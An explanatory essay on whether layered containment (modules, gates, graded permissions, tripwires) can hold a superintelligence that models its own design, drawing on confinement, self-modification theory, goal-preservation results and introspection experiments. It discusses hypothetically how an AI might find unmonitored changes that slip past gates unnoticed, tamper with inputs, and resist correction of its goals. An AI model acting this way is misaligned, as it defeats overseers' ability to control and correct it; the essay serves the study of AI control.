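# Can layered containment hold a superintelligent AI that understands its own design?

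## What is layered containment, and what is the dispute about?

Layered containment is a proposal for keeping control of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Containment means limiting what an AI can reach or change, whatever its goals are. In the layered form, designers build the system from separate parts, put its abilities behind checks and give it different permissions over different parts, so that an attempt to rewrite itself into something dangerous would probably fail. The main challenge is that a superintelligence might understand its own design well enough to find parts it can change without harming itself or being noticed.

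Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), memory or surrounding software. The usual worry, as Salib (2026) summarises it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, is that an AI that could improve itself would do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. Each improvement would then make the next one easier, until people could no longer control the result. Salib doubts that AIs will want to improve themselves.

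Milder self-modification already happens. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers agents that rewrite their own scaffold, the ordinary software that runs a model, stores its memory and connects it to tools. One of them, the Self-Taught Optimizer, uses a language model to write several improved versions of its own program and keeps the one that scores highest on a given scoring function. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes its weights as well as its scaffold. Barriers against self-modification may not cover an AI that builds a successor, meaning a separate new AI.

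### Modules, gates, layers and graded access

A module is a part of a system with a defined job and a defined interface to the other parts. Engineers like modules because they can repair one without disturbing the rest. Modules are also useful for containment, because a barrier has to be placed at a boundary between parts.

A gate is a check that must approve a request before the system can use an ability or change a component. In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026), for example, the agent proposes an operation, a check compares it with a written contract, the operation runs, and a further check examines the result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists commands to physical equipment, connections to networks and databases, and the choice of tools among the things that gates can restrict. It also separates limits that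 designers impose from limits that rest on the AI's own inability or refusal. Containment can rely only on the limits that designers impose, because a system that rewrites itself may also change what it is unable or unwilling to do.

A layer is one of several barriers that must all fail before a forbidden change or action succeeds. Two barriers built the same way may give little more protection than one. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails kept apart because a single AI that writes both tends to repeat the same patterns in each.

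Graded access replaces a single yes or no with several levels of permission: read, propose a change, change with approval, and change freely. Operating systems have long done something similar with protection rings. For AI agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers prohibit changes to the weights but let an agent write new skills, which are small stored programs that it can reuse. Each skill first runs in an isolated test environment with no access to outside services or live data. If it passes, it moves to a staging library, and a human reviewer decides whether it goes into use. The system logs every change, and operators can reverse any of them.

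### From confined programs to contained AI

The problem of containing an untrusted program is older than the worry about superintelligence. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to call any other program would ensure this, but Lampson judged such total isolation "quite impractical", since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information out. He instead required that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined too. Some component must therefore be trusted, and in Lampson's case it was the supervisor at the heart of the operating system. A containment's trusted core is the small set of components that must work correctly for it to hold.

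Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into storage that others can read, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels not intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine. There was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. An AI that learns on the job can hardly meet that condition.

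Philosopher Nick Bostrom carried the question over to AI in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's term for limiting what an AI can do is capability control, as opposed to motivation selection, which tries to give the AI suitable goals. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* sets out the main methods of capability control:

- boxing, which cuts down the AI's contact with the world
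- incentives, which make cooperation pay
- stunting, which holds back its abilities or information
- tripwires, which shut it down if it crosses a line

All of them have costs or gaps. A boxed AI must still affect the world to be useful, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from the little information it gets. A commentary published by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) stresses Bostrom's point that developers must have their method in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, since they may be unable to constrain it afterwards. The summary adds that these methods may only stall a superintelligence while people look for something better. A later essay, *Option control*, is somewhat more hopeful. It treats an agent's options as the product of its environment and its capabilities, and argues that the tools for limiting both deserve study for superintelligence,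 even if some control over motivation also proves necessary.

The layered design comes from computer security. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) asks how researchers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, without knowing its motives. It defines a container as an addition to the software the AI runs on that maintains certain guarantees whatever the AI does. A container should block unintended channels in and out, protect the logs, support reliable checks and shutdown, make runs repeatable, allow a clean reset afterwards, and isolate simultaneous tests from one another. The escape routes the paper considers are, broadly, flaws in the surrounding software, flaws in the AI's own code, features intended to allow self-modification, and persuasion of the people in charge.

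In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) argued for several layers because an AGI might find flaws that no human knows about, so the whole must stay secure when a component does not. Every major sandboxing and virtualization product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. With several layers, the AI can start probing an outer layer only after it has broken the ones inside, and alarms give the developers a chance to shut it down in between. They sorted barriers into five categories: physical isolation, restrictions built into the programming language, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers inside a real one) and instruction-by-instruction emulation. They advised combining different categories, because techniques within one category share strengths and weaknesses. Alexey Turchin later extended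 the approach into a multilevel model.

Babcock and colleagues made a weaker claim for containment than the one in the proposal. They called it a tool for testing AIs while researchers work on better goals, and "not a long-term solution". They also wanted developers to keep details of the barriers secret from the AI, and in particular to stop it from studying its tripwires. If a superintelligence can work out its own architecture, that secrecy weakens or disappears, and the other layers have to contain the AI without it.

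### A six-part example

Suppose a superintelligent system runs a materials laboratory, and its design borrows from an architecture that AI researcher Yann LeCun has promoted for years. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the architecture's parts: perception, a world model, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module that scores outcomes, short-term memory, and a configurator that adjusts the others for each task. Part of the cost module is hard-wired, so training cannot change it, and part is a trainable critic. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) still presents a modular architecture of this kind as the long-term aim, with guardrail objectives that constrain the search for actions. The laboratory system keeps the planner, world model, evaluator and memory, and adds a tool interface and a gatekeeper.

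| Module | Job | Depends on | The system's right over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Proposes sequences of experiments | World model, evaluator, memory | Change with approval |
| World model | Predicts the results | Memory | Change with approval |
| Evaluator | Scores the predictions against the laboratory's aims | World model | Read |
| Memory | Stores results, notes and unfinished plans | Tool interface | Change freely |
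| Tool interface | Operates the equipment and returns results | Planner, gatekeeper | Propose a change |
| Gatekeeper | Approves or refuses actions and changes | The staff's policy, the requests that reach it | No access |

The trusted core consists of the gatekeeper and whatever software and hardware enforce the last column. The evaluator is read-only because a system that could rewrite its own scoring could change what it pursues. LeCun's design has a hard-wired cost for the same reason. Memory is open because the system could not learn from its experiments otherwise. A self-model is a system's internal description of its own parts and how they depend on one another. The laboratory system's self-model would resemble this table, but in far greater detail and possibly with corrections that the designers never thought of.

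### The argument for layered containment

1. Designers can build a superintelligent system from modules that affect one another only through defined interfaces.
2. They can grade the system's rights over each module, so that it does its work without free control of the parts that matter for safety.
3. Any self-modification that would make the system dangerous has to pass several gates.
4. The gates have different weaknesses, so an attempt that gets past one will probably fail at another.
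5. An attempt at dangerous self-modification will therefore probably fail.

People often leave premise 4 unstated, though the word "probably" in the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a harmful change must get past three gates, each of which would wrongly pass it one time in ten. If the gates fail independently, all three will pass it one time in a thousand. But if there is also a one-in-twenty chance that the system finds a single insight that gets it past all three, the change's overall chance of getting through rises to about one in twenty. A fourth gate vulnerable to the same insight would barely lower that chance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise states that the value of layered safeguards depends partly on the vulnerabilities they share.

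In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) give a proof about gates on outside actions that assumes nothing about the AI's intelligence or goals. They liken their aim to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity when active control is lost. They treat the AI as a box that may emit any action from a fixed set of types, in any order. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before an action, the action, its outside effect and the state afterwards. They prove that if an abstract model of the surrounding software always satisfies its policy, and the real software matches that model step by step, then the real software's policy holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions. They did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework for running AI agents, and a proof checker verified the result.

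The theorem covers every sequence, including those that an AI with a perfect self-model would choose. The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the checked interface, the policy forbids the right things, and the underlying hardware and operating system work correctly. The method can cover tampering with training infrastructure, because that requires an outside action, but it cannot verify whether what the AI writes is true.

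### The challenge from self-knowledge

1. A superintelligence could form an accurate self-model, including the gates and what they check.
2. With that self-model it could predict what a change to one part would do to the rest.
3. It would find some parts that it can change without damage to itself and without setting off any alarm.
4. Changes to those parts, perhaps several in combination, would be enough to bring about what the gates exist to prevent.
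5. Layered containment would therefore fail even if every gate worked as designed.

AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the early version of this argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture. He argued that a sufficiently powerful system with almost any goal would gain from improving itself, but that a careless change could spoil its behaviour for the rest of its future, so it would study itself in detail first. It would treat any barrier to a useful change as one more problem to solve. Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to stop self-improvement, and preferred to work on making self-improving systems behave well.

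This argument concerns an idealised goal-seeker and is not based on any experiment. It explains why such a system would have a motive to look for alterable parts, which supports premises 1 and 2, but it does not establish that the search would find anything useful. That is premise 4, on which the two arguments conflict. If every dangerous change has to pass several gates, no collection of ungated changes can be dangerous. In the laboratory, the system may write anything to memory, and both the planner and the world model draw on memory. The defender of containment has to show that nothing written there could turn the planner into something the staff would have refused to approve, while the critic has to show that something could.

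### Three senses of "safe to alter"

How strong the challenge looks depends on what "safe" means.

A "safe" change may mean one that leaves the system working. If the laboratory system rewrites its world model and its predictions stay as good as before, the change was safe in this sense. This is an engineering question about dependencies, and an accurate self-model is the right tool for answering it, so this part of the challenge is well founded. Existing agents already find workable changes to their own scaffolds, though largely by trying candidates and testing them, which takes less self-knowledge than is assumed in the challenge. This alone does little to weaken containment, since a system can work perfectly and still have every gate closed to it.

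"Safe" may also mean that the change leaves the system's goals intact. Omohundro expected systems to protect their goals, which can help containment, because a system that cannot tell whether a new planner would still pursue its current goals has a reason not to adopt it. A better self-model would remove that reason. Staff may want to revise the system's goals, however, and *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-modification in pursuit of a goal can make an agent more resistant to later correction. Such a change would be safe in the sense of preserving the system's goals, but it would make them harder for staff to revise.

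In the remaining sense, a change is safe if the gates allow it. Whether they do depends on the policy and its enforcement, so understanding alone cannot turn a refusal into an approval. The laboratory system could know exactly how to rewrite its evaluator and still have only read access to it. A self-model could, however, reveal where the policy permits more than its writers intended, or where a change has effects that no gate checks. The critic's phrase "without anyone noticing" also applies here, because a change that the gates permit raises no alarm.

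A system trying to escape its limits would look for a change that is safe in all three senses and also gives it something the staff meant to withhold. If the designers had set the permissions well, it could fail to find one even with a flawless self-model. In the laboratory, the system would start with memory, the only module it may change without asking.

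## Could an AI work out which of its own parts are safe to alter?

A change to the laboratory system's memory would spread through the world model and the planner to the evaluator and the tool interface, and then return to memory as new results.

Suppose the system saves space by storing the average of repeated measurements instead of each one. Nothing crashes, and the memory module works as well as before. But the world model now learns from data with no scatter, so its predictions become overconfident. The evaluator, whose code has not changed, gives good scores to experiments that used to look doubtful, and the planner starts choosing them. Some weeks later, the laboratory has used a lot of material on runs that the old system would have skipped.

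A system with an accurate self-model could predict this. It would list the modules that depend on the one it means to change, then the modules that depend on those, and continue until it found no more. If it started from memory, the list would include the world model, planner, evaluator and tool interface, as well as the gatekeeper, because a changed planner sends it different requests. The list includes all six modules wherever the search starts, so no part of this system is safe to alter on the grounds that nothing else depends on it.

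A change can still be safe if the neighbouring modules keep receiving the same inputs. If a faster memory returns the same answers to the same queries, for example, the system doesn't need to trace the effects of installing it. The system then has to establish that a new part behaves like the old one, or differs only in harmless ways. To do that, it needs a description of itself and a way to judge a proposed replacement.

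### Can a program contain a full description of itself?

It might seem impossible for an AI to work out which of its own parts are safe to alter, because it would need a complete description of itself. A description of the whole program stored inside that program would also have to describe itself, then the description of that description, and so on. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, because the copy alone would be as long as the whole text.

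The way round this is to store a recipe instead of a copy. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from anywhere. One line of the programming language Python is enough:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template, and %r marks a gap in it. (Inside a template, Python uses %% to stand for a single percent sign.) The command at the end uses the template twice, as the text with the gap and as the text that fills it, quotation marks included. It then prints the result, which is the line above.

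The mathematician John von Neumann had used the same trick in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, a controller that runs the two in turn, and a blueprint of these three parts. The blueprint does not have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it.

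*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that von Neumann's machine also has parts that are plainly safe to alter and parts that are not. Random damage to the constructor, copier or controller produces offspring that cannot reproduce, but if the machine has an extra module with some other job, a random change to that module's blueprint produces offspring that do something new and still reproduce.

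Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, is the general result behind both constructions. Write run(e) for the function that program e computes. Let f be any procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. Then there is a program e for which

run(e) ≃ run(f(e)),

where ≃ means that the two give the same output for every input. However f transforms program texts, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If f turns each text x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. In practice the theorem lets a programmer include the instruction "take my own source code and do the following with it" in any program, and guarantees that a program with that behaviour exists.

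Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-modification. Their procedure simulates a program for at most T steps, passes a record of the run to an evaluator V, and passes V's verdict to a modifier M, which writes a new version. Calling the simulator S, they obtain a program ω with

run(ω) ≃ run(M(V(S(ω)))).

ω reads its own source code, simulates itself for T steps, scores the result and outputs a revised version, which runs next. The limit T is essential because without it the simulation might never finish, and Kleene's theorem would not apply.

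Complete self-description is therefore not paradoxical, so premise 1 of the challenge from self-knowledge is at least coherent. This doesn't show that any actual AI resembles ω, and Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only fragmentary knowledge of themselves.

### What complete self-modification requires

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about programs of this kind. According to their completeness theorem, a program built like ω can reach any source text through a finite series of self-modifications, and every program along the way can still examine and rewrite itself. The program can even replace the machinery that does the rewriting, by storing new machinery as inert data, handing control to it, and only then discarding the old.

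The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its proof works by trying possible texts in order of length, with an evaluator that accepts every one. Going through all the texts of just 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem therefore shows what a system could reach in principle, but not what it would find or choose. The model also assumes that any text the program outputs as its next version will run, whereas a gate is meant to stop some versions from running.

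Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. A safety rule in the program's own source isn't guaranteed to hold, because the program can rewrite both the rule and the evaluator that enforces it. An unconditional guarantee requires an enforcer that the program cannot modify. In the laboratory, the trusted core serves as that enforcer.

Their necessity theorem runs in the other direction. They define complete self-modification as the ability to write any content into any region of one's own source while leaving the rest as it was. They make two assumptions:

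- The system receives no outside supply of its own code.
- The system computes each change itself, from data it can access. This excludes random damage and edits by other agents, though outside reward signals are allowed.

Any finite system with complete self-modification must then contain a description of its whole body and an interpreter that can expand it. If the system is asked to make no change, the new version must match the old one symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to output its entire source. It would get any region it couldn't access wrong. Since it cannot hold a literal copy of itself, it must hold a description from which the interpreter can produce the source.

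If both assumptions hold, designers can prevent complete self-modification by hiding part of the code from the AI. The laboratory system cannot read its gatekeeper, so it cannot reproduce itself in full or rewrite every part of itself at will.

The AI could still make partial changes to its planner, world model and memory, and the challenge from self-knowledge requires only a few well-chosen ones. The assumption about outside supply is also hard to guarantee for a system that learns from technical writing, since some of that writing may describe its own components. A superintelligence might infer what a hidden part does from how it responds, which would give it a working equivalent, though not the exact text the proof requires.

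The proof is also limited because it treats every change as the output of a complete new version. Much ordinary software changes by editing one file in place, and a program that does this can leave a hidden region alone, or might even overwrite it, without knowing what it contains. Secrecy does little to protect the hidden part of such a system, which is safe only because the system has no permission to write there.

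### Can a system prove that a change is safe?

A program may have its full source code and still be unable to tell what a revised version would do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program is a good planner. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given computation finishes. We would write a program that runs the computation and then, if it finishes, acts as a good planner. This program is a good planner exactly when the computation finishes, so the checker's verdict on the program would tell us whether the computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every computation.

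Zhang and colleagues apply this to self-improvement. They assign each program a utility that depends only on what it computes, and count a program as good enough if its utility reaches a threshold. If some programs pass and others fail, no evaluator can always tell which revised versions would pass. An evaluator that always returns a verdict will sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one. The program ω can reach every possible version of itself but has no general way to recognise the better ones.

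It would be a mistake to conclude that a superintelligence could never know whether a change was safe. Rice's theorem excludes a single method that works for all programs. Plenty of particular changes are easy to check, such as replacing one sorting routine with another when a proof exists that both sort correctly. A cautious system could restrict itself to changes it can verify. (Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but checking every possible state of a large machine is hopeless in practice.)

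The theorem also limits the gatekeeper, which cannot correctly judge every possible rewrite of the planner. It can refuse any rewrite it cannot verify, but it will then turn down some harmless improvements. Undecidability gives neither the system nor its overseers a general advantage. Any advantage depends on how many useful changes each can check.

#### The Gödel machine

Computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that makes only changes it can prove to be worthwhile. In Zhang and colleagues' account, this program, the Gödel machine, consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its rewards and costs, its initial state and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a proof that

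utility(switch to the new code now) > utility(carry on searching).

The right-hand side includes every better change the machine might find later, so a proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. If the searcher finds such a proof in time, the machine makes the switch. It can replace almost any part of itself this way, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent and the utility can be expressed formally, every such change is the best the machine could make at that moment.

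But axioms can be consistent and still be false. In the laboratory, they would have to describe how a nearly worn-out furnace behaves, and perhaps how the staff would react to a new planner. The machine also rejects every good change whose benefit it cannot prove. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems have stopped requiring proof, even some that are still called Gödel machines. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, relies on benchmark scores instead.

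#### The Löbian obstacle

A different difficulty arises when a system has to trust the reasoning of its own later versions. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The *Tiling Agents* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for such questions, equates this trust with being able to prove that whatever a later agent concludes will be true.

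Imagine an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system F, that the action serves its goal. It is considering an improved version of itself that will use F and follow the same rule. It cannot list in advance everything the improved version will do, since there would then be little point in the improvement. What it needs is a general assurance about statements P of the form "this action serves the goal":

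if F proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, prevents an agent from vouching for an improved version's reasoning as a whole if both use the same formal system. A formal system F strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if F proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The agent can therefore vouch for the improved version only one action at a time, after finding each proof itself. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent could avoid it by giving the new version a weaker formal system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, though they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

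How much this obstacle matters depends on whether a capable system would insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. The paper also sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

#### Testing in place of proof

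Human engineers usually test a change rather than prove it safe, and a superintelligence could do the same. Zhang and colleagues themselves use a form of testing. Their program ω evaluates a change by running a simulation of at most T steps, which always finishes. Some current systems also look beyond a version's own score. The Huxley Gödel Machine, for instance, estimates how well a version's descendants are likely to do.

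Testing gives only limited confidence. If a new planner completes 3,000 independent trials without a fault, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, provided the trials resemble later use. That may be enough for one change, but a system that makes 10,000 changes, each with a one in 10,000 chance of permanently damaging it, has only about a 37% chance of avoiding such damage. It can do much better if it can reverse its mistakes, but reversal fails when a mistake affects the part that would have detected it. A change that works well during testing and badly afterwards would also pass.

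Containment makes testing harder. The laboratory system cannot try a new planner on real equipment without approval, so it would have to test the planner in a simulation that draws on its own world model, and any error in that model may carry over into the test. A superintelligence would still probably find many changes that leave it working, since engineers with far less ability do this every day with the systems they maintain. It would seldom be certain that a change was safe, and less so when the gates kept it from testing on real equipment.

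### Would a change keep the system's goals?

Testing whether a change preserves the system's goals is harder, because a system with new goals may still work perfectly well. Read-only access protects the evaluator's formula but not the meaning of the numbers that go into it. Suppose the evaluator rewards alloys according to one number in the world model's output, predicted strength. The system gets approval to rewrite the world model, and in the new version that number refers only to strength at room temperature. The evaluator's code is unchanged and still read-only, but the laboratory now pursues alloys that may shatter in the cold.

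In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) expected advanced systems to take great care when altering themselves. He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have unless something counteracts them, and one of these is to protect its goals. The 2008 lecture gives the example of an agent that loves books, which a mutation or a malicious suggestion turns into an agent that burns them. That outcome is terrible by the agent's present goals, so it has reason to guard against such a change. It also has reason to make its goals explicit first, since its designers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm.

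Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. A system might have an unusual goal that refers to its own stored goal. It might delete parts of its goals to save storage if it never expected to use them. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge, and let others know, to deter attacks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which a system gives up some of its goals to avoid something worse.

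Omohundro's argument is informal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that make decisions in one particular way. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function (or decision rule) it will use at the next step. No gate restricts which replacement the agent chooses or when. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and is discounted by a factor γ for each step into the future.

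They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in which utility function they use to judge the future and who they expect will choose the actions in it.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either version | In favour | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current self | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
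| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its changed self | Against harmful changes | Resists correction |

The running example is a chess program that discovers a fault that lets it replace its own utility function. The hedonistic agent adopts a function that always returns 1. Its expected total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, and it has no further reason to play chess. The realistic agent uses its current utility function to judge the change. It keeps that function because it would win fewer games with one that rated every outcome equally.

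Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal decision rule, every later version it turns itself into will choose actions that score just as well by the original utility function. If a replacement rule would act worse in a situation that might arise, choosing it has a lower expected value than keeping the present rule, so an optimal agent does not choose it. The same holds at each later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as a speed-up that doesn't affect its behaviour. An ignorant agent doesn't consider how a change would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent to ruinous changes and may make one.

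This complicates the idea of hiding a system's design from it. Secrecy makes it harder for the system to find useful changes, but if the system has some write access, secrecy also makes it more like the ignorant agent, liable to damage itself or its goals by accident. If the laboratory system did not know how the evaluator reads the world model, it could cause the alloy problem unintentionally.

The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that the agent is a perfect optimiser and that it knows which of its actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues regard relaxing the second assumption as an important next step. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with inputs, so the chess program might keep its utility function but alter the board that reports the score. The realistic agent's stability is good only if its initial goals are good, because it will resist its designers' attempts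 to correct wrong ones. An agent whose designers meant its goals to improve with learning may also prefer to stop learning.

### Would the system want to change itself?

Everitt and colleagues assume an agent whose goals are written down in a utility function that it can inspect. Modern AI systems learn their goals in training, and Salib argues that this gives them a strong reason to leave themselves alone. (Salib treats words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors: the system acts as if it had these states.)

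Training rewards a system according to an objective function, a formula that scores its results, but the goals the system learns may only partly match that formula. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need before it opened the last chest.

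An AI whose objective function rewards making paper clips might come to care about bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It could train an improved version with the same objective function, but that version might discover that casting is faster than bending and come to care about casting instead. The new version would score better on the objective function, but the original AI would have created a powerful rival with no interest in bending. The original would like to copy its real goals across, but they are scattered over billions of parameters and it doesn't know how to find them. People who try to build AI that shares their goals face the same problem.

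Some ways for an AI to improve itself look less risky. It could make exact copies of itself, which would have the same goals. But training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, so the goal it learns may refer to itself, as in "the metal that I bend", which would make each copy a competitor. The AI could also build faster hardware and leave its code alone. Salib accepts that this carries relatively little risk for the AI, but it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and thinking much faster might give the AI new goals.

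Salib thinks that whether an AI acts on these reasons depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and alignment, which here means making an improved version share its goals. Salib first rates the danger that each of the six possible orders poses to people, then asks how dangerous the world would be if that order turned out to be likely.

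| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves to the limit at once | High | Low |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has the other two | Low | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has the other two | Low | Low |
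| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High | Low |

The last column follows from what would make each order likely. If AIs tended to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. If AIs tended to solve alignment before they could see the risk, alignment would have to come about more or less by itself.

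Salib thinks it by far most likely that an AI would learn to recognize the risk of building a smarter AI first, then how to build one, and finally how to align it. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might be dangerous, a small number can build a better one, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would probably find these problems hard in the same order. Salib therefore predicted that, if the choice were left to the AIs, progress would level off for a time at about human ability. Continued progress under human direction does not refute this, since Salib expected that people might continue anyway.

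The argument dates from May 2024, and its evidence about AI abilities comes from GPT-4, which could explain the risks but was not yet much good at AI research. The ranking of the three capabilities looks less secure now. Salib holds that a system needs to understand goals, and how they can diverge, before it can deliberately improve itself. But the self-modifying agents that Zhang and colleagues survey improve by generating variants, testing them and keeping the ones that score well, which requires no awareness of risk. Salib could fairly reply that these agents are tools doing what their designers set them to do, whereas the argument concerns systems that pursue their own goals. But if such tools develop into goal-seeking systems, the ability to improve themselves will have come before awareness of risk, which is the only order that Salib does not ultimately rate as low in danger.

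A second problem is that an AI with a reason to avoid a change may still have a stronger reason to make it. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal as it is, and 10 units if it improves and its goals survive. If losing its goals would leave it with 0 units, improving is worthwhile whenever the goals have more than a 10% chance of surviving. If the improved version would instead work against the old goals and leave it with minus 20 units, the chance has to exceed 70%. The decision therefore depends on how bad a failure would be and how well the AI can estimate the odds. An AI that expects its operators to replace it soon has less to lose by taking the risk.

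Salib's argument works best against retraining, which is its most important limit for layered containment. The laboratory system could reorganise its memory or write itself a better search routine without changing the weights that hold its learned goals. The alloy example shows that even changes outside the weights can shift what a system pursues. But they are smaller than retraining and easier to test and reverse, so a careful system might well accept them.

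Self-knowledge also weakens Salib's argument. If a superintelligence understood itself well enough to find its learned goals among its parameters, it could carry them over to a new version, and would lose its main reason for refusing to retrain itself. But knowing its modules, permissions and gates is much easier than reading its own weights. A system could understand its scaffold very well and have only a vague idea of where its goals come from. It would then have good reason not to retrain itself, but much less reason to leave its memory, tools and plans unchanged.

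All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether the changed system is still the same one. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a modified system counts as a changed version of the old one, and not as a different system, only relative to something that stays fixed. Perrier represents updating the system and telling its parts apart as two mathematical operations. If the order of the two makes no difference, the distinctions between parts survive the update. If the system can also rewrite how it tells its parts apart, those distinctions may not survive, and whether it is still the same system then depends on which standard an observer chooses to hold fixed. Existing self-modifying systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, do not reach this point because some part of them stays fixed. The argument is abstract, and it does not establish that a real system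 would lose track of its goals. The laboratory system would not reach that point either as long as its gatekeeper and evaluator stayed out of its control, since the staff could use them as the fixed standard.

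## How much do present AI systems know about their own design?

It is mathematically possible for a program to contain a complete description of itself, but researchers have had to run experiments, mostly on language models, to find out what existing AIs know about themselves.

An AI can learn about itself in two ways. It can introspect, in which case what it reports depends directly on its internal state at that moment. It can also learn from outside, by reading research papers, manuals or its own source code, or by inspecting its weights with software tools, much as a person might learn about their own heart from a textbook or a scan.

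*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for distinguishing introspection from repeating what a model learned in training. Among other things, an introspective report must change when the internal state changes, and the model must not be able to infer that state from text it has already written. A model that calls itself a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) is usually right, but it is repeating something from its training and has not examined itself.

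A system can use a piece of knowledge in the same way regardless of how it learned it. The source matters more to the designers, who can withhold manuals and tools but have little control over what a system learns from its own workings.

### Can models predict and describe their own behaviour?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about what they would do in imagined situations. A typical question gave a prompt and asked for the second character of the model's reply. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. If the knowledge came only from the training examples, the second model should have predicted the first model's behavior as well as the first model did.

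Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers more accurately than the other model did. On sets of questions it had not trained on, Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

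Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions of its own behaviour would change when its behaviour did. They took a GPT-4o model that could already make such predictions and trained it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no examples of predicting the new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

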